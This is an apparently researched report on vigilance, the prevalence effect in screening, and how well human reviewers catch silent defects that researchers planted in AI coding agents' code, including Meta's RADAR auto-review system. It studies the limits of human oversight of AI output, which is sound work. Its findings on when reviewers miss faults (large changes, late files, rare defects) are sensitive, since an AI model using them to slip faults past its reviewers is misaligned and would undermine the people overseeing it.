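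Researchers cannot tell from data of this kind whether videos weaken attention, people with weak attention are drawn to videos, or something else causes both. Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Depressive symptoms precede and drive problematic smartphone use in Chinese medical students*, which followed students over time, found that trouble concentrating predicted later problems with phone use. *Taming the endless scroll?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 563 Chinese students whose answers fitted a model in which inattention leads to boredom, and boredom to compulsive viewing. The review also reports that Austrian students who scrolled for more than four hours a day had a weaker brain response to unexpected stimuli, which could be a cause or an effect of the scrolling.

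Heavy phone users may also differ in temperament rather than in their ability to pay attention. *The mediating effect of attentional impulsivity between mindfulness and problematic smartphone use* compared 42 problematic smartphone users with 48 normal users. The problematic users described themselves as more impulsive, but they did about as well on tests of selective, sustained and divided attention. With only 90 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

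Experiments are better evidence of cause. Some test whether a phone distracts people merely by being in the room, and the effect is close to zero. *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 4,368 participants, found an effect of −0.02 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six meta-analyses on different mental functions and found a significant effect in only one. A silent phone on the engineer's desk probably doesn't distract her unless she uses it.

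*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which people installed an app that cut off their phones' internet access for two weeks. The 467 participants had an average age of 32, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Their sustained attention improved on an objective test, though they knew that their phones were blocked and may have tried harder as a result. If the gain is real, constant internet access lowers attention, but at least part of the loss is reversible within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with lasting damage.

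### Ability, surroundings or effort

The evidence best fits the explanation that adults can concentrate about as well as before but now work in more distracting conditions. The d2 results show no clear decline in concentration over a few minutes, Mark's figures come from workplaces full of interruptions, and attention improved when Castelo and colleagues removed one source of distraction. It is also plausible that people, especially the young, are less willing to make an effort, given the faster and less accurate work on the d2 test and the hasty readers in PISA. A decline in the underlying ability has the least support, but it remains possible for long tasks because none of these studies gave adults the same hour-long test twenty years apart.

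The three explanations lead to different predictions for an overseer in a quiet room with one task. Suppose the engineer reviews the refund code there, with her phone outside and her messages off. If only the surroundings have changed, she should read as well as an equally skilled engineer did in 2004. The quiet room would then be an easy and valuable remedy, since Mark estimates that people need about 25 minutes to get back to a project after a diversion, and a single message could therefore take up much of an hour's review. She would still become worse at detecting problems during a long watch, but people did so long before smartphones existed.

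If her ability has weakened, the quiet room will help much less. She will start well but miss more faults towards the end of the change than her predecessor would have, however hard she tries. Her employer will have to give her shorter pieces to review, or find out whether practice restores her stamina.

If she is less willing to make the effort, she can still read all 1,400 lines but will probably stop when she sees that the tests have passed. Silence won't make her more willing. She needs a reason to keep reading, such as feedback on planted errors she missed and enough paid time for the review.

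An employer could separate these explanations by planting errors evenly through long code changes and having comparable reviewers check them at their usual desks, in a quiet room, or in a quiet room with a bonus for every error found. If reviewers catch more errors in the quiet room without a bonus, distraction was part of the problem. If they catch still more with the bonus, lack of effort was also part of it. Errors that reviewers still miss near the end of a change, even with the bonus, suggest a limit on ability, though that limit may not be new.

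## Watching for rare faults: the clock test and baggage screening

Systematic study of the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the faint blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, the observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

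### The clock test

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the clock test, in which observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the pointer's 1,200 movements were signals. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

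Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Observers who took the break recovered fully. In another group, the experimenter telephoned after an hour and urged people to try harder. Their detection rose sharply, so they could evidently still see the skips. Warning people beforehand that more signals would come at a certain point made no difference. Rats and jumping spiders also show a vigilance decrement, getting worse at responding as a session goes on.

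### Why detection falls

Some theories hold that keeping watch uses up a limited mental resource. Others hold that the task is so dull that people's minds wander and they miss signals. Resource theories predict a steeper decline when the stream is faster, and boredom theories predict the opposite. Most experiments find a steeper decline at a faster pace, which favours the resource theories. The telephone call is harder for them to explain, though, because a message to try harder doesn't give people any rest.

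Expectation may also play a part. Observers tend at first to overestimate how many signals will come, and they report fewer as they learn that signals are rare. After reviewing 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude that no single explanation will cover all the findings and that several causes often operate at once. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat the cause as unresolved in *Advances in vigilance research*.

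The size of the decrement is also in dispute, because fewer hits can mean that observers have become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower d′) or more reluctant to report a signal (higher c). The largest meta-analysis (See et al., 1995) covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average sensitivity loss of 0.71, measured against the statistical noise in each experiment. This suggested a real loss of discrimination across many kinds of task.

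Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of this loss could be an illusion. In most vigilance tests, people raise almost no false alarms. When they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms have little room to fall, so the calculated d′ drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers showed people a stream of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of animals without four legs to produce more false alarms. In that group, false alarms fell along with hits, and sensitivity held steady.

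Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it is wrong to dismiss them all. In their own laboratory, sensitivity fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 during the session, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other researchers reanalysed a large study that used the same kind of test and found evidence of lapses, moments when people were not attending at all, rather than the apparent loss of sensitivity. It therefore remains uncertain how much of the fall in detection is a loss of ability.

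### When targets are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage. Their volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate was four times as high when only 1% of the images contained a target.

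Part of this may be motor habit. Someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key two hundred times may press it again before they have finished looking. But habit is unlikely to be the whole cause, because people also search differently when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look directly at fewer of the objects in each image.

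Wolfe's group then tried seven remedies, listed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one remedy raised detection. The group inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

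Trained staff also do worse at spotting targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained American airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and kept some of this improvement in the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

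*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. The researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

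The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. At low prevalence, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback that stresses misses has the opposite effect. In one mammography task, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer.

### A thousand items with ten faults

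Suppose two people each check the same 1,000 items, of which ten are faulty. One misses 10% of the faults and the other misses 40%. In experiments, changing only how common faults are can produce roughly this range of miss rates. Both people have a d′ of 2.12, like Reviewers A and B in the earlier example, so they differ only in how readily they reject an item.

| | Misses 10% | Misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
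| Faults found | 9 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 198 | 30 |
| All mistakes | 199 | 34 |
| Criterion, c | −0.22 | 0.81 |

(Counts rounded to whole items.)

The second checker misses four times as many faults but makes far fewer mistakes overall. If every mistake counts the same, she is doing the better job, and a manager who judges staff by overall accuracy will push them all to work as she does. The first checker finds three more faults but raises 168 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, those false alarms take 28 hours to clear up, which is worthwhile if the faults are bombs but not if they are spelling mistakes.

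To catch more faults without raising more false alarms, the second checker would need a higher d′, which requires better training, a clearer display or more time on each item.

### Short shifts and rotation

European rules limit how long airport screeners may look at X-ray images at a time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) quotes the regulation, under which screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing them for at least ten minutes. At a checkpoint, they usually rotate to another position, such as searching bags by hand.

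*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an airport security expert's belief that the 20-minute limit, which does not come from research on baggage, derives from vigilance experiments such as Mackworth's. The researchers tested the limit at an international airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The two groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of test threats, respectively.

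This result is weaker support for hour-long shifts than it first appears. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. They worked in a separate room, away from the noise of the checkpoint. When asked afterwards, they said the best session length was about half an hour.

Detection fell over time only when the flow of bags was heavy, and held steady when it was light or average. An earlier airport study found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Boredom cannot easily explain a decline that appears only when people are busy. Simple exhaustion doesn't fit well either, because the screeners in the four-month study got faster over time and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were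 saving effort, perhaps without noticing.

Breaks do seem to make the work less unpleasant. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) found that performance did not fall over a simulated hour of screening, with or without ten-minute breaks, but screeners who took breaks felt less distress. There is little evidence about rotation itself. In the four-month study, screeners in both groups either changed position or rested after a session, so the results cannot show whether changing tasks refreshes people as well as resting does.

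In the field study, differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from adjusting the length of their shifts.

### False threats in the X-ray stream

Many airports also use threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, between 1% and 4% of bags receive one. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. The projections are meant to let screeners see threats more often, keep them motivated and measure how many threats they catch. Some researchers now propose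 using deliberately planted errors in a similar way in the oversight of AI.

The method is a fairly good measure of screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projections also caught more of the real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their rate for projections, so a projection score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

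Some projections are too easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of projections for flaws, and Buser and colleagues put the unrealistic share at about a third. A screener can learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. The system also reuses images, which may be one reason scores at the airport rose over the four years. Once the system has shown that a bag contains no projection, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag contains no threat.

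There is much less evidence that projection improves the detection of real threats. Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets suggest that it could, but targets in those bursts were far more common than one bag in 25. Most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images, about the rate that projection achieves, and people still missed many of them. Projection may help more through feedback, since a screener can learn that she missed a false gun, whereas nobody tells her when she misses a real one. Similar remedies have a discouraging record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, calls the effect "particularly stubborn", and in the breast-screening task of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not raise detection above what a second screener achieved.

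### Watching a stream and reading a text

An observer who missed a skip of Mackworth's pointer could not look again, whereas someone reviewing a code change can study it for as long as they like. Mammograms also allow this, and the results from them differ sharply from those of the clock test. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied the screening of more than a million women in England, about 1% of whom had cancer. The 360 specialists chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over up to 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours.

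The specialists did change how they worked. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They had probably become more reluctant to recall anyone, which here mostly spared healthy women a needless scare. In a similar shift in Norway, false recalls fell by 19% over the first hundred cases of a session, while detected cancers fell by only 5%.

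Mackworth's results are therefore a poor guide to how the engineer will read her 1,400 finished lines. They apply better if she watches the agent live and has to keep up with it. The prevalence effect is more likely to apply to finished work, since it also appears when people can look at an image for as long as they like. After fifty sound changes in a row, she has good reason to expect the next one to be sound too.

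Reading also makes demands that these tasks don't. A screener spends about four seconds on a bag and can forget it before the next one arrives, but an engineer who loses track of the logic halfway through a change may misunderstand the rest. However, a program is more varied than a moving pointer, which may help her stay alert. In some experiments with complicated displays, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. In others, more complexity made the decline worse.

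It also takes longer to measure a reader's performance than a screener's. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener to tell better screeners from worse ones with modest reliability. At the airport, 2.9% of bags had a projected threat, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags, which takes less than 12 hours at five bags a minute. A programmer who reviews ten changes a day would need well over a year to review 3,400 changes.

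Screeners also know in advance what a gun or a knife looks like, but the lines that cause the double refund look like ordinary code.

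## Who catches the hidden fault: laboratory studies of code checking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted silent defects in an AI coding agent's work to find out how often people catch faults that look like ordinary code. Thirty-six programmers aged 19 to 35 each used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automated checks and a comment named the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when to hand it in.

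One task resembled the engineer's refund problem. The agent had to work out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. A member with a charge of €50 and a refund of €50 should have a total of zero, but the program would give €50. A careful reading of the code would expose this fault, as would a test with a charge and an equal refund, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

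Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. A defect counted only if they repaired it, so a general suspicion that something was wrong was not enough. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable program. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the program merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

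The average therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, and it is a poor estimate of what reviewers miss at work. Silent defects were also far more common than in most real code, which should have made them easier to catch, given the prevalence effect. But nothing was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

### Where the checking broke down

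Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs, the messages to the agent and some of the video to reconstruct how each person checked the code. The 43 failures fall into five groups.

| What happened | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
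| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

Few people accepted the code without checking it. More than half of the failures came from people who checked in ways that were unlikely to expose the fault. They ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In another task, a successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a case that did, and saw the program fail.

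This is weak evidence about sustained attention, because most tasks took about ten minutes or less. Performance also did not decline over the session. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, which they began after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks after this feedback, but they recognised defects far more often. Practice may explain some of the gain. The rest of the gain suggests that people had missed faults they were able to find, much as Mackworth's observers detected more skips after the telephone call.

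Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% (two of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (eight of 14), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds in larger groups, delegating to agents every day does not by itself make people better at checking them, and employers should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the code.

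### Confident and wrong

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they left a defect in the code (4.12 in the first round and 3.94 in the second) as when they fixed it (4.30 and 4.22). Seeing their own results did not significantly change this. A manager will therefore learn very little about whether defects remain by asking reviewers how confident they are.

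Asking how thoroughly she checked is somewhat more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But a rating is informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Participants also rated their checking after each task, so those who had just found a fault had good reason to feel thorough.

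*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the same gap with much shorter material. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers propose that people review AI-written assertions about what a program must do, rather than the whole program. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged whether such assertions correctly described short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

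In signal detection terms, rejecting an incorrect assertion is a hit, so the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate 26%. These pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.6, far below the 2.12 of the imaginary Reviewers A and B, which means the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. The figures also give a criterion of about 0.33, which means the programmers were too inclined to accept assertions.

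The hardest assertion described a function that returns the values two lists have in common, each value once. The assertion looked sensible but failed if the first list contained a value twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised that it was wrong. The assertion was only about two lines long, so fading stamina is unlikely to explain the result. To see the fault, a reader has to think of a list with a repeated value.

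Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no explanation, though this difference may be due to chance. Their confidence still rose significantly. Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that programming experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy, which seems at odds with the result for Python skill in *Looks Fine to Me*. Skill may matter more when people have to devise a test and repair the code than when they judge a single line, but neither study tested this.

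### Does more time find more faults?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Finding a defect lengthens the task, because the person then has to repair the code and test it again, so this difference does not by itself show that participants would have caught more defects if they had taken longer.

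According to the typing records, participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when they fixed it and 2.5 minutes when they missed it, while typing time differed by less than a minute. Most of the extra time therefore went to something other than writing code. Participants may have been reading and thinking, but some of the time may have been spent waiting while the agent made the repair.

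Time alone doesn't determine whether participants find the defect. They did best on the refund task, where they spent an average of 6.1 minutes, the least of the six tasks. Nearly all of them missed the defect in the timetable task, though they spent 8.7 minutes on it.

Kaufman and Murali's participants did not have to repair anything, yet they took 123 seconds to recognise an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. With correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about equally long. It is still uncertain whether spending longer helped participants recognise incorrect assertions or suspecting a fault made them spend longer. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked, and those who suspected a fault often then looked for an example to confirm it, so some of the extra time came after the suspicion.

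Experiments that assign people more or less time are better evidence of cause. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes one in which people testing software by hand found fewer defects under time pressure. In another, people reviewed written requirements, a task closer to reading code. They also found fewer defects under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.342). More time may well help reviewers, but these experiments do not establish that it does when the work is mainly reading.

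Looking at code for longer does not necessarily mean checking it better. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Participants rested their eyes on labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but the length of the jumps between resting points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The study did not score how many faults people found. Dissanayake and colleagues did, and no pattern of eye movement reliably separated the defects people fixed from those they missed.

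### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure renewed participants' scrutiny and that a single success was enough to relax it. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

This explanation fits only part of the data. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of the failure had worn off, they should have returned to about that rate, but they did far worse. Perhaps the correct task made them more trusting than they had been at the start. The 9.1% is at least as likely to be a fluke, since it comes from only six people. The difference between 50% and 9.1% remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment does little to correct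 for the possibility that those six people happened to be weak checkers. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### Working memory and scattered defects

The most direct test of whether mental capacity limits code review predates AI agents. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor they didn't know. Reviewers saw 31 lines with three defects in the small change, and 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine in the two large ones. The researchers had deliberately inserted 19 of the 22 defects. The median participant took 84 minutes to complete the whole experiment.

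Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a test of working memory. They had to remember between three and seven letters while solving a simple arithmetic problem after each one. They earned one point for each letter they recalled correctly, up to 50.

Baum and colleagues distinguished localised defects from delocalised ones. A localised defect, such as a boundary check that is off by one, is visible in one place. To find a delocalised defect, such as the engineer's double refund, the reader has to combine knowledge of several parts of the code. In the small change, for example, two files each looked fine alone, but one defined an operation that takes a column's old position before its new one, and the other supplied the positions in the opposite order.

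The researchers measured the link between memory and defects found with Kendall's τ, which compares people two at a time. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the person with the better memory found more defects, and D the number in which that person found fewer. For delocalised defects, τ was 0.24, so the person with the better memory did better in about 62% of such pairs. For localised defects it was −0.01, and for all defects together 0.05, neither of which suggests any link.

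The paper does not report how much of the variation working memory alone explains. A standard conversion, r = sin(πτ/2), turns a τ of 0.24 into a correlation of about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the variation in delocalised defects found. This estimate is rough because the conversion assumes the data follow bell curves, and each person could find at most six such defects. A model that combined working memory with review time, regular review practice and the setting of the experiment explained 54% of the variation. For all defects together, working memory did not improve the model, and review time alone explained 28%.

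The true link could be somewhat stronger than the measured one. The participants had unusually good memories, and many scored near the maximum, which makes differences harder to detect. Dozens of people also gave up during the large reviews, and they had done worse than average on the small one. But the study measured memory without changing it, so something else that goes with a good memory might explain the result. A good memory also appears to be necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalised defects.

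Working with an AI assistant may use up some of this capacity. According to *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how programmers understand code, AI assistance increased mental workload at every level of experience. Participants still had to understand the code, and also had to compare the assistant's explanation with their own understanding. Without AI, participants who knew the programming language better read more efficiently than the others, but the assistant increased their workload just as much.

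### The size and order of the change

The size of the code change made a much bigger difference than memory. Baum and colleagues' participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at one type of fault, values supplied in the wrong order. Participants found it 38 times out of 50 in the small change. In the 490-line change, they found it 17 times out of 50 when that change was their first large review and 18 times when it was their second.

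Growing tiredness therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, although people did hurry through the second large review. They spent 21 minutes on it, compared with 30 on the first, and found fewer defects overall. The drop on large changes was not significantly greater for people with weaker memories. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether large changes overloaded reviewers or made them less willing to try.

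Suppose that reviewers' working memory fell by 0.28 standard deviations, the same relative size as the ten-year fall in PISA reading scores. By a rough calculation from the researchers' model, the average reviewer, who found 2.1 of the six delocalised defects, would then find about 0.17 fewer, a loss of 8%. In comparison, detection of wrongly ordered values fell by more than half when reviewers were given a large code change instead of a small one. Working memory is only one part of reading capacity, so the comparison doesn't settle how much a general decline in reading would matter. But it does suggest that an employer worried about missed faults should look first at how much code each reviewer gets at once.

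In the controlled experiment described in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), reviewers who received a large change split into smaller parts reported fewer false problems but did not find more defects.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether showing related parts of a change next to each other helps reviewers. When the parts of each file stayed together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour in the best order and 5.5 in the worst, but the difference was not statistically significant, with 18 people in that comparison. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports firmer evidence on order, from a later experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants. Reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent less time on later files.

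The effect looks much smaller in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 code changes from 182 open-source projects. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were involved in later bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. This is a loose measure, since a file may need a bug fix for reasons unrelated to the reviewed change. Each additional file in a change also lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds of a comment on a file in the engineer's 23-file change are less than a third of what they would be in a ten-file change. More comments would not necessarily have helped her, though, because the files that reviewers commented on most were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

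## Code review at Meta and other companies

Meta reports in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) that the average change a person landed, or added to the shared codebase, grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. The company attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give a figure. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

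Together, the two growth rates give a rough estimate of how much more there is to read:

2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

Each developer would have about 3.1 times as many lines to review as a year earlier, assuming that both figures describe the same changes, that each change still gets the same number of readers, and that reviewing is spread across developers as before. A developer who used to spend five hours a week on review would need 15.5 hours to read everything at the old pace, or would have to read about twice as fast to finish in 7.5 hours. The estimate is too high if a few very large, repetitive changes pulled up the average, because reviewers don't read those line by line.

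Longer changes are also harder to review well. Meta's changes only doubled in length, so review quality probably suffered less there than in the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, where the large changes were at least seven times as long as the small one. When a change spreads over more files, more of its code sits near the end of the file list, where reviewers tend to miss more faults. The evidence that hurrying makes reviewers miss faults is weaker.

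### How RADAR sorts changes

Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. It works in five steps.

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. Some automated tools apply a fixed rule, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one. People vet the rule once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. A tool that uses a language model can write different code each time, so RADAR examines each of its changes separately.
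2. RADAR applies eligibility rules. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting) and code that needs additional reviews. One of Meta's AI tools works from preset prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in a live service) in the past 60 days and people seldom rejected or reversed them. Human authors must meet requirements on role and experience.
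3. A machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes qualify if a person wrote them. The limit is usually 20% for AI tools and 50% for runbooks with a strong safety record.
4. A language model reads the code. It looks for harmless kinds of edit, such as added logging or tidier formatting, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if every edit is of a harmless kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the change to a person.
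5. Automated checks with fixed rules must pass before the change lands. Changes from AI tools also wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. An author whose own change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, and RADAR waives even that review if the change meets stricter criteria.

Meta's divisions can set their own limits. One division effectively ignores the risk score for changes from automated tools and relies on the language model's reading.

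The engineer's refund code would probably go to a human reviewer because it changes what the program does and affects payments, and the financial-reporting rule might exclude it anyway. RADAR could give her more time to review the code by clearing easier changes from her queue, but she would still have all 1,400 lines to read.

### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the reversal rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

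These comparisons don't establish that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it handles changes chosen for their low risk. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes then cause incidents at 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average rate, while the other 90% of changes, which cause the remaining 40% of incidents, do so at 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times the average rate. A flagged change is therefore about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, and this difference exists before RADAR's language model reviews any code. RADAR's actual limits are much stricter, and the eligibility rules remove further risks.

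The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues seem to divide reversals and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land. If they counted only faults in changes that RADAR landed, the better denominator is those 331,720 changes. Both rates would still be low, with the reversal rate a little over half that of other changes and the incident rate about one thirtieth.

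One footnote is more relevant to how RADAR compares with people. Experts examined every incident, and Adams and colleagues appear to mean that the experts thought a human reviewer would have missed them all. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts were judging in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Their judgement also doesn't cover faults that never became incidents. The engineer's double refund, for example, might annoy customers for months before anyone classed it as an incident.

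Meta later relaxed the limit on the risk score from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not decline, but they report only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after Meta relaxed the limit. They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. If they mean that changes took 330% longer with human review, RADAR cut the time by about 77%.

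A fair test would send a random half of the changes that meet all of RADAR's conditions to human reviewers and plant the same faults in both halves. Without such a test, the results support only the conclusion that Meta can let many routine changes through with few visible failures.

Even that would help reviewers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and RADAR lands 400 of them, including one faulty one. People then have 600 changes to review instead of 1,000, so with the same hours they can spend two thirds longer on each. This extra time is the main gain, because the share of faulty changes in their queue rises only from 2% to 3.2%, which is probably too little to weaken the prevalence effect much.

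Developers learn the codebase partly by reviewing one another's work. Routing by risk reduces that learning, and incident counts don't measure the loss. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable so far, because RADAR mostly handles changes unlike those that people usually review, but they warn that the balance may change as RADAR takes on more.

### Reviewers' own accounts

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who had worked in the field before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

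Smaller groups of about 240 to 320 people answered the other questions about what had changed. Those who saw no change make up the rest of each row.

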